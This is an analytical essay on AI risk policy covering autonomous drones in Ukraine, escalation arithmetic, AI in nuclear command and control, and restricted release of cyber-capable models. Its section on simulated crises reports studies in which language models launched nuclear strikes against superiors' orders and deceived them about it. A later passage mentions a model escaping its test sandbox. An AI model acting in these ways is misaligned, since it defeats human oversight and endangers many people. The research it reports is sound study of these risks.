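The best-documented autonomous attack on people took place in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, who concluded that nobody was steering the drone. It had a camera but no antenna, and it flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. Its onboard computer held images of the terrain, and its code listed the kinds of object it could recognise and attack. An operator had apparently programmed it to fly to the petrol station, where it chose its own target, such as a propane tank.

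Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone hit the wall of a block of flats before it could reach the target it had selected, and exploded near people sheltering below.

This is good evidence, though all the investigators were on one side of the war. Reporters photographed computer modules in the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that it had made the modules. But according to Meduza, the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. So it is a little more certain that Russia is flying drones of this kind than that this one chose its own target. It is also unclear whether the drone meets the CCW's definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person had chosen the petrol station and left it to pick an object there.

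An earlier Ukrainian case rests on one manufacturer's claim. In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, whose company had supplied the technology, told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. In his account, as reported by Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a military unit sent quadcopters (ten, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom) towards the front, where they searched an area and attacked whatever their software recognised as a target. Nobody could watch or stop them. The unit later sent piloted drones, which found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

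Nobody filmed the attack, Kokhanovskyi wasn't there, and something else on the battlefield could have killed the soldiers. The date is also uncertain, because both outlets place the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the best-known one near Bakhmut was in 2023. Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer questions about the test. Tom's Hardware nonetheless reports as fact that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers autonomously in 2024.

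The evidence from Libya is even weaker. A 2021 United Nations report suggested that a Turkish quadcopter, the Kargu-2, might have attacked people there autonomously in 2020. Lrytas notes that the report gave no specifics, and according to Glavcom nobody confirmed any deaths.

Nearly all the AI in Ukraine's drones does less than this. In 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that his forces had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, though those machines may have had remote operators. The Decoder's article on the announcement also cites an earlier report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, which found no weapon on the Ukrainian battlefield that searched for, selected and attacked targets by itself. That finding predates the strike in Zaporizhzhia. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI features, about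 0.5% of that year's production.

The most successful of these features guides a drone over the last stretch, after its pilot has chosen the target. CSIS found that it raised the share of small piloted drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, mainly because the drone no longer needs a stable radio link. Jamming is one of the main defences against piloted drones, so it also gives armies a reason to automate more. Aguirre's assumption that half the drones would succeed seems more plausible given these results. But a person had selected each of these drones' targets, and hitting a vehicle doesn't necessarily kill anyone.

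The evidence on price is mixed. CSIS reports a guidance module that costs $50 to $100. Tom's Hardware reports that the kind of computer found in the Molniya drones, which also had to recognise targets, starts at $249. The computer alone costs well over Aguirre's price for a whole drone and about 25 times Turchin's limit. It is still cheap for an army, so price is a serious obstacle to killing billions of people but not to killing many thousands.

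Ukraine's defences are also cheaper than Turchin expected. Zaporizhzhia has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and its defenders have placed plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Listening stations that cost about $500 each can detect a drone by its sound from up to 4.8 km away and report it within 12 seconds, but the network covers only about 20,000 square kilometres, or about 3% of the country. A drone flying at 100 km/h would cross 4.8 km in less than three minutes, leaving people far less time to find shelter than the half hour that Aguirre's critic imagined.

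Some of the defence is becoming autonomous. Small Wars Journal describes a planned battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need a person only for the final step. A ban limited to weapons that target people would still permit such interceptors.

Ukraine's defence ministry has also imposed a small category restriction, which bars AI from carrying out the final stage of an attack without a person. Glavcom reports that this rule kept the technology tested near Bakhmut from wider use. One Ukrainian major told New Scientist that his regiment always keeps an operator in control. The policy may not last. Officials have been discussing looser rules with manufacturers, and former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July that Ukraine was testing drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. He described attacks on fuel stores and military equipment, and nobody has reported any deaths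 from them.

The autonomous attacks reported so far have been small. About six drones flew in the group that attacked the petrol station, though Russia launched several waves, and the claimed test near Bakhmut involved ten. These cases show that an army can leave the choice of target to a cheap computer, but not that anyone could direct 200,000 drones at once or that a city would be defenceless against them.

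### How machines might escalate a war

In the second route, autonomous weapons make war more likely, which they could do without being especially intelligent or carrying out a massacre. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that a government that sends machines instead of soldiers expects fewer deaths among its own troops, so voters have less reason to object. This makes it easier to start a war of aggression against a weak opponent. It also makes limited clashes between equals more likely, and some of those may grow into a wider war.

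Speed could make such a clash harder to contain. For example, two rival navies might have armed drones patrolling the same strait. If one drone turned sharply to avoid a collision, and the other side's software classified the turn as an attack and fired, the first side's drones would fire back. Dozens of vessels could be fighting before an officer on either side saw what was happening. By then each government would have losses to explain and might believe that the other had started it.

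Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" for this reason in its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*. It also worries about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. That problem extends to early-warning and decision-support systems, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover.

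Aguirre also argued that opposing autonomous weapons could interact unpredictably. An army wants to know what its own weapons will do, but if an enemy can also predict how they will react, it can set traps for them. The army therefore has a reason to make its weapons flexible and hard to predict. When both sides do this, neither can know in advance how their machines will behave when they meet. Better AI might not solve the problem, because it would improve the opponent's machines as well.

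The experimental evidence for this is thin. Jones quotes researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, who found that "the speed of autonomous systems did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame". A wargame can show that a sequence of events is plausible, but it cannot measure how often real governments would let it happen, since the players know that nobody will die.

Aguirre's critic thought several of these arguments conflicted with one another. If autonomous weapons were so likely to start an accidental war, leaders would be unlikely to regard them as a safe way to fight. If nobody could tell who sent a drone, its victim couldn't retaliate at once. The critic also doubted that more precise weapons had ever made states much keener to fight, because governments go to war mostly over national interests. Even if small clashes became more common, the critic argued, they might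 be less severe.

Aguirre replied that machines reduce the attacker's physical and financial risk, and cited American drone strikes as a case where lower risk had led to more violence. He admitted that those strikes had not so far led to war.

The apparent contradiction about safety doesn't refute his argument. A leader might wrongly believe that sending drones was safe, or might be right about the danger to soldiers but wrong about the danger of a larger war. The point about severity is harder to answer, because this route to catastrophe requires a clash to escalate into one.

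### Comparing the expected deaths

Autonomous weapons could save soldiers' lives, and Aguirre asked how much extra risk of nuclear war would cancel out that benefit. Suppose that N people would die in a war between human soldiers, and that the war has a probability Pn of leading to a nuclear war that kills M people. The expected number of deaths is

N + PnM

Now suppose that autonomous weapons replace the soldiers, so that none of the N people die, but that the probability of nuclear war becomes Py. The expected number of deaths is then

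PyM

Subtracting the first from the second gives (Py − Pn)M − N. Autonomous weapons therefore lead to more expected deaths whenever

Py − Pn > N/M

Aguirre's essay gives a different expression for the difference, (Py − Pn)(M − N), which doesn't follow from his two terms. It would be correct if N people died in every war that stayed conventional, with or without autonomous weapons, and M people died in every war that became nuclear. But then autonomous weapons would save nobody in a conventional war, and any increase in the probability of nuclear war would make them worse. Using the correct expression barely affects his conclusion if the increase is large, but it counts the lives that autonomous weapons save.

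With N = 50,000 and M = 4 billion, the threshold N/M is 0.00125 percentage points, or one extra nuclear war for every 80,000 conventional wars. The other rows assume different death tolls.

| Deaths avoided in the conventional war (N) | Deaths in a nuclear war (M) | Increase in probability that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 4 billion | 0.00125 percentage points |
| 1 million | 4 billion | 0.025 percentage points |
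| 50,000 | 1 billion | 0.005 percentage points |
| 50,000 | 1 million | 5 percentage points |

The last row represents a nuclear war in which both sides avoid cities, which Aguirre's critic thought possible. Autonomy would then have to be thousands of times more dangerous to cancel the same benefit. But the calculation overstates the benefit of autonomous weapons by assuming that they save all N people. Civilians would still die in a war between machines, and armies would still send some soldiers.

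For the first three rows, even a small change in the probability of nuclear war matters, whether it is an increase or a decrease. A small increase could outweigh the soldiers' lives saved. But if autonomous weapons made nuclear war less likely by 0.00125 percentage points, they would save 50,000 lives on average, in addition to the soldiers. The answer therefore depends on whether Py is higher than Pn, which the two sides dispute.

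The critic's argument for a lower risk is that, other things being equal, an incident is less likely to escalate when fewer people die at the start. If an enemy kills twenty sailors, the public may demand revenge and leaders may find it hard to back down, whereas a government that loses twenty drones has lost only equipment. This is plausible for a single incident, but governments might also send drones into dangerous places more often because they have less to lose, and enough extra incidents could outweigh the lower risk of each one. If each incident were half as likely to escalate but incidents became three times as common, the overall risk would rise by about half.

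The critic also estimated how many lives automation might save. At the time, about 87,000 people a year were dying in wars involving states. If automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save roughly 650,000 lives over thirty years.

Aguirre weighed this kind of benefit against the risk of a nuclear war between major powers, estimated at between 0.5% and 20% over the next few decades. If such a war killed between one and seven billion people, increasing its probability by a tenth would cause between about 500,000 and 150 million deaths on average. The critic preferred middle values of 10% and four billion, which give 40 million deaths, and accepted that this would outweigh the lives saved. But the critic considered the assumed increase of a tenth too pessimistic.

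On those middle values, however, a far smaller increase would be enough. A 10% chance of a war that kills four billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and 650,000 is about 0.16% of that, so autonomous weapons would cancel their own benefit if they raised the chance of nuclear war from 10% to 10.016%. Nobody can measure a change that small, or tell whether it would be an increase or a decrease. The war in Ukraine can't show whether such weapons make governments more willing to start a war, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting when they began testing them.

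If the escalation argument is right, the most widely discussed ban would do little to prevent escalation. The ICRC's proposal covers weapons that target people, but the drones in the imaginary strait attack only vessels. Aguirre feared fast and unpredictable fighting between autonomous systems, but he did not want to prohibit weapons that mainly defend against missiles or other uncrewed machines. The proposed limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate, and on how many attacks it may make, would address escalation more directly, because they would give people a chance to intervene before a clash spread.

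Founders Pledge goes further and advises donors not to concentrate on a binding ban. It recommends confidence-building measures, which are steps that help rivals avoid misreading each other's military behaviour, and it would begin with the few states most likely to build and use these weapons. Aguirre had higher hopes for a treaty, partly because he saw it as practice for governing advanced AI.

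## AI in nuclear launch decisions

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought AI combined with nuclear weapons was much more likely than drone swarms to cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They thought drone swarms were unlikely to cause one soon because existing means of mass destruction can do the same harm for less money.

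A rule that only people may decide to launch nuclear weapons would restrict the narrowest of the four categories. But that decision comes at the end of a long process, and AI could affect every part of the process.

### From a warning to a launch

In the United States, satellites would detect a missile attack first, from the heat of the rocket engines, and radars would pick up the missiles some minutes later. Officers would judge whether the attack was real and, if they thought so, connect the president to a call with senior commanders, who would set out options that planners had prepared long before. Only the president can order a launch. Crews in silos, submarines and aircraft would check that the order was genuine before carrying it out.

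A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can take less than 15. Officers need part of that time to assess the warning, and sending an order takes more, so the president may have less than ten minutes to decide.

| Stage | How AI could enter | Does a rule reserving the launch decision to people cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Classifying heat and radar signals as an attack or as something harmless | No |
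| Intelligence | Estimating an enemy's intentions, or finding its missiles and submarines | No |
| Planning | Matching weapons to targets and drawing up options | No |
| Advice | Recommending an option, or predicting the enemy's response | No |
| Authorisation | Giving the order | Yes |
| Execution | Transmitting the order, checking it and firing | Partly, because software could still carry out a person's order |

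AI is already used in some of the stages before a launch decision. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission, where they help to interpret large amounts of data. That description could cover anything from maintenance schedules to attack warnings.

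The Pentagon plans to link sensors and commanders across all the armed services and use AI to organise and analyse the incoming information. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that one of the plan's five priorities is to bring nuclear command and control into the same network. An error in software meant for conventional war could therefore reach the people who advise on nuclear war.

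### How a person could still launch by mistake

False warnings of nuclear attack are older than modern AI. In November 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet strike because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced warnings of missiles that didn't exist. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system misidentified sunlight on clouds as rocket engines and reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles.

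Better software might have caught all these errors, but it could also make new ones. Nobody has recorded a real nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train a warning system on missile tests, space launches and simulations. They couldn't be sure how it would classify a harmless event unlike any of these.

AI could also weaken a safeguard. American officers look for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, normally satellites and radar, because the same fault is unlikely to affect both. If a single AI system combines the data from both before anyone sees it, an error in that system can make the sensors appear to agree when they don't.

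The Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warned that the speed of AI could leave leaders less time to deliberate and defuse a crisis, though he accepted that AI might also identify threats more accurately (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). In principle, AI could also give leaders more time. If software cut the assessment of a warning from five minutes to two, the president would have three more minutes to decide.

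An enemy's AI might reduce the time a country has to decide whether to launch. If the country feared that the enemy could find its mobile missiles and submarines, it would have a reason to launch early, before it lost them. A rule requiring people to make the launch decision wouldn't help, because those people would still be more frightened and rushed.

The third problem is excessive trust in automated advice. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three people. The Patriot's computer had classified the British jet as an incoming missile, and the crew, who had very little time, accepted this and fired. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software.

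Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested trust in AI advice on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, some with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. Officers and presidents may behave differently from members of the public who have nothing at stake, but a president who knows only a little about AI might also trust it too much.

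Some simple arithmetic shows how trust can cancel the benefit of better warnings. The expected number of mistaken launches a year is roughly

f × a

where f is the number of serious false warnings that reach the decision-maker each year, and a is the chance that any one of them leads to a launch. All the figures below are invented.

| Case | f | a | Expected mistaken launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide, without AI | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 years |
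| AI improves warnings, and people stay as sceptical as before | 0.02 | 0.001 | 1 in 50,000 years |
| AI improves warnings, but people trust them more | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 years |
| AI decides, and launches on every warning | 0.02 | 1 | 1 in 50 years |

In this example, keeping a person in charge makes a mistaken launch a hundred times less likely than full automation does, even if that person trusts the machine too much. But the risk is still twice what it was without AI, even though nobody has broken the rule. The last row overstates the risk of full automation, because a military that automated the decision would presumably require more evidence than a single warning.

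### What governments have promised

The commitments so far differ in how much of the launch decision process they cover. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep people in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review made a similar promise that year. The word "informing" would cover early warning and intelligence. But an officer who glances at a screen and passes on the machine's conclusion is arguably still involved.

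In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first time the two countries had stated the principle together. Their understanding doesn't cover the use of AI for warnings, planning or advice. It isn't a treaty and has no provision for checking compliance.

American law adds little. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement of policy carries no penalty. A 2023 bill would have gone further by denying federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it never became law.

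The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted on 1 December 2025. Member states demanded human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including any AI in it. They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The text mentions malfunctions, hacking, automation bias and shortened response times, so its drafters had clearly considered the early stages.

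The General Assembly vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). Six of the nine votes against came from nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China abstained. No nuclear weapons state voted in favour (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026).

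Britain and France opposed a resolution that took note of their own promise on human control. They may have objected to the breadth of the demand, or to non-nuclear states telling them how to run their arsenals. The American reasons are also uncertain. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an American warning about "centralized control over a critical technology", but the delegation gave that warning to explain its vote against a companion resolution on military AI in general.

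Resolutions of this kind are not binding, and most of the countries that could carry this one out voted against it. Most of its supporters have no nuclear weapons.

### What changed in 2026

Nuclear diplomacy as a whole went badly in 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February. The Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, where the three Western powers had made their promise four years earlier, ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026).

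More governments nonetheless endorsed human control. On 19 October, India told the General Assembly that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", but its principle, like the Biden–Xi understanding, covered only that decision.

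A month later Donald Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two leaders agreed that people should always be "involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but involvement is a weaker requirement than control. Bessent didn't mention nuclear launch, although a nuclear strike would surely count as a major military action.

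The Chinese account is even vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI "under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. It is therefore hard to tell whether the agreement broadens the 2024 understanding or replaces it with something less precise.

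Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no time frame, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up an AI safety channel in September. The channel may be a more practical step. If it works, one government could use it to tell the other that a machine had malfunctioned.

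At a U.N. conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

### Language models in simulated crises

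No government is known to have put a language model in charge of nuclear weapons, but several researchers have tried it in games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), a model played the leaders of eight invented countries. Each turn, every leader chose from actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Some games began peacefully, others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

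Five models each played ten games in each of three scenarios, for a total of 150 games. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to be helpful and avoid harm. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. Fujimoto and Benz stress that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers, though they occurred with most of the models. The version of GPT-4 without the later training was the most violent.

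*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu et al., 2025) reports 14,400 simulations with 12 newer models. In each, a single model had to act under pressure when its goals conflicted, for instance when success seemed to require a catastrophic action. Some models launched nuclear strikes against their superiors' orders, and some deceived their superiors about it. Models that reasoned better were no safer. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out such behaviour, so the results show that it can happen but provide little evidence of how often it would.

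Kenneth Payne of King's College London used more recent models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in crises over matters such as territory, resources and regime survival. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, making 21 games and more than 300 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The simulation sometimes escalated an action further than the model had chosen, to imitate accidents in war.

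At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever surrendered or gave in to an opponent's demands, even when it was losing badly, and threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive as a stated deadline approached. This is worrying because leaders may have ten minutes to decide whether to launch.

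Twenty-one games is a small sample. If 20 of them involved nuclear use and each game were an independent draw, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of nuclear use would run from about 76% to almost 100%. The games weren't really independent, because the same three models played all of them. More games would not settle whether Payne's rules made nuclear use more attractive than it would be in a real crisis.

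*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and their choices varied with the model and how the experimenters had set it up. When models simulated a discussion among several advisers, the discussion was implausibly harmonious. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its decisions.

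This experiment can't show that humans would have used fewer nuclear weapons in Payne's games, because it didn't rerun those games with people in place of the models. Reid Pauly's 2018 study of declassified American war games found that senior officials and officers were usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but their games involved different crises and rules, and they also knew they were playing a game.

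These simulations are good evidence against the idea that models trained to be harmless will reliably refuse to use nuclear weapons. They are much weaker evidence about real command systems. A warning system that classifies heat signals is very different from a chatbot playing a president, and a military would probably retrain any model it used for advice. The prompts may also lead a model to write the kind of crisis found in thrillers. In a real system, a person would have to act on the model's output before a weapon was launched.

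Having a person make the launch decision is reassuring only if that person is willing to disagree with the model. Researchers could measure how much AI advice changes experienced officers' decisions by giving it to some officers and not to others, in the same simulated crisis and with the same deadline. This would be more useful than another game between chatbots.

### Is the rule worth having?

A country whose submarines would survive a first strike can retaliate hours or days later, so it gains little by letting a machine launch within seconds and would lose little by accepting a rule against it. Russia and the United States are both safer if an American computer cannot start a nuclear war by mistake. Each has a reason to restrain its own machines even if it suspects the other of cheating, which is unusual among arms limits.

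The main objection is that a promise to leave launch decisions to people would prevent nothing, because no nuclear power plans to do otherwise.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system often called the Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. In most accounts, once the leadership had switched it on in a crisis, sensors would look for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command. If both conditions held, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a bunker. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States should consider its own automated system because new weapons were leaving leaders too little time.

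War games with human players suggest how a government might come to want to automate nuclear launch decisions. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a nuclear crisis game with 580 players and varied what they knew about cyber vulnerabilities in their own and their opponent's nuclear command systems. Players who knew that their own system was vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but the vulnerability encouraged some of them to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it. A promise now not to automate launch could therefore matter later, when a government is more afraid.

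Perimeter also shows that a rule requiring a human to decide is less clear than it seems. The system may satisfy that rule because the officers in its bunker are human. But if those officers know only what the sensors report, and have orders to launch when certain lights come on, the machine has in practice made the decision. A clearer rule would specify who must decide, what they must know and whether they are free to refuse.

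The other objection, which is correct, is that nobody can check compliance. No nuclear power will let a rival inspect its command software, and outsiders can't tell whether the person who ordered a launch deliberated or simply followed a recommendation. But verification matters less here than it does for a limit on the number of warheads, because a state that secretly automated its launch decision would mostly be increasing its own risk of an accidental war. The exception is a state that expects an attack on its leaders, but it might well prefer to announce an automated system, since a secret one would not deter anyone.

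A rule requiring a human decision for any nuclear launch seems worth adopting, although it would probably reduce today's risk very little. Nuclear war may account for a large share of catastrophic risk, but launches without a human decision make up only a small part of that share. Much more of it probably comes from false warnings, haste and misplaced trust.

A wider rule could address some of those dangers by requiring, for example, that decision-makers receive evidence from at least two kinds of sensor that has not all passed through the same AI system, and that AI never present a recommendation without the data behind it. The British and French promise about "informing" decisions could already cover both requirements if the two governments interpreted it that way. Governments would give up more under such a rule, because it would limit systems that armed forces are actually building. Observer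 Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) argues that rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit the General Assembly's approach, and both would make a wider rule harder to agree on. Each nuclear power could still begin on its own by publishing which parts of its command systems use AI and what a person must do before anyone acts on the output.

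## Limiting access to models with dangerous biological or cyber capabilities

A company can decide by itself, within days, who may use a model it has built, so restricting access does not require a treaty. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access to models that were unusually good at breaking into computers.

Before releasing a model, the developer tests it on sample tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or answering a virologist's questions. The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, usually one in its own safety policy. If the model reaches the threshold, or the developer can't rule out that it does, the developer restricts access. It may withhold the model entirely or release it with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous.

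The developer then gives vetted users access to the model's full capabilities, which they use to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. These repairs matter most because without them, the restriction would only postpone attacks until somebody else released a comparable model.

### How long the ability stays scarce

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this delay "preparation time". Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates the length of the delay by comparing open-weight models with earlier closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. The researchers tested the models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

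GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lagged by 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind in overall ability.

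Suppose that attackers get a dangerous ability only when an open-weight model catches up, and that defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every m months. After t months they have fixed a fraction

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

The lags in the table come from AISI, but the repair times are invented.

| Time defenders take to fix half the flaws | Fixed after 4 months | Fixed after 7 months | Fixed after 10 months |
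|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 6 months | 37% | 55% | 69% |
| 12 months | 21% | 33% | 44% |

With a repair time of six months, shortening the lag from ten months to four cuts the share of flaws that defenders fix in time from 69% to 37%. These percentages may overstate how well defenders are protected, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If a system has five flaws and each independently has a 55% chance of repair, the chance that defenders fix all five is about 5%. Other protections, such as monitoring and separate networks, may still stop the attack.

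AISI warns that its figures can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large improvements in two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the usual lag applied, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November, but it may be taking longer. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of the attack work.

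Restricted release might lengthen the lag. The Decoder suggests that distillation (training on a better model's answers) may partly explain Kimi K3's results. If the better model refused to answer questions about attacking computers, a model trained this way would learn little about the subject.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders access to Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public. The first users included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to prevent AI driven cyberattacks*. About 50 organisations had access at first. On 2 June Anthropic added some 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most partners, a major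 attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

A week later Anthropic began withholding dangerous cyber abilities instead of the whole model. It released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, and to selected Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. The public waited only about two months for a model of this class, though without its strongest cyber abilities. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports the company's claim that the new version is better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of the closed environment in which Anthropic tests it.

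Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that defenders found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks, most of them in the partners' own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

Outsiders can't check most of these claims, because Anthropic withholds details until users have had time to install fixes. The security expert Bruce Schneier objects to this secrecy, and in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* he also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. AISI's tests suggest he is wrong about overall cyber ability, since they showed one of the largest jumps the institute had seen. But Anthropic accepts that public models can find many flaws too. Companies using one of them, Opus 4.7, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, so defenders evidently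 didn't need a restricted model for all of this work.

Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which unpaid volunteers often maintain. The table shows Anthropic's own scans of such software. The May figure for reports comes from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and the May figure for repairs comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

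| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers repaired | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of repairs by about 3. Even if all 629 repairs were to flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws in more than five months, which implies a repair time of at least seven and a half months. At that rate, defenders would fix at most 31% of the flaws within AISI's four months and 48% within seven. Some reports were mistaken, so the share of real flaws fixed may be higher. But a repair protects only the users who install it, and it can show attackers where other users are still vulnerable.

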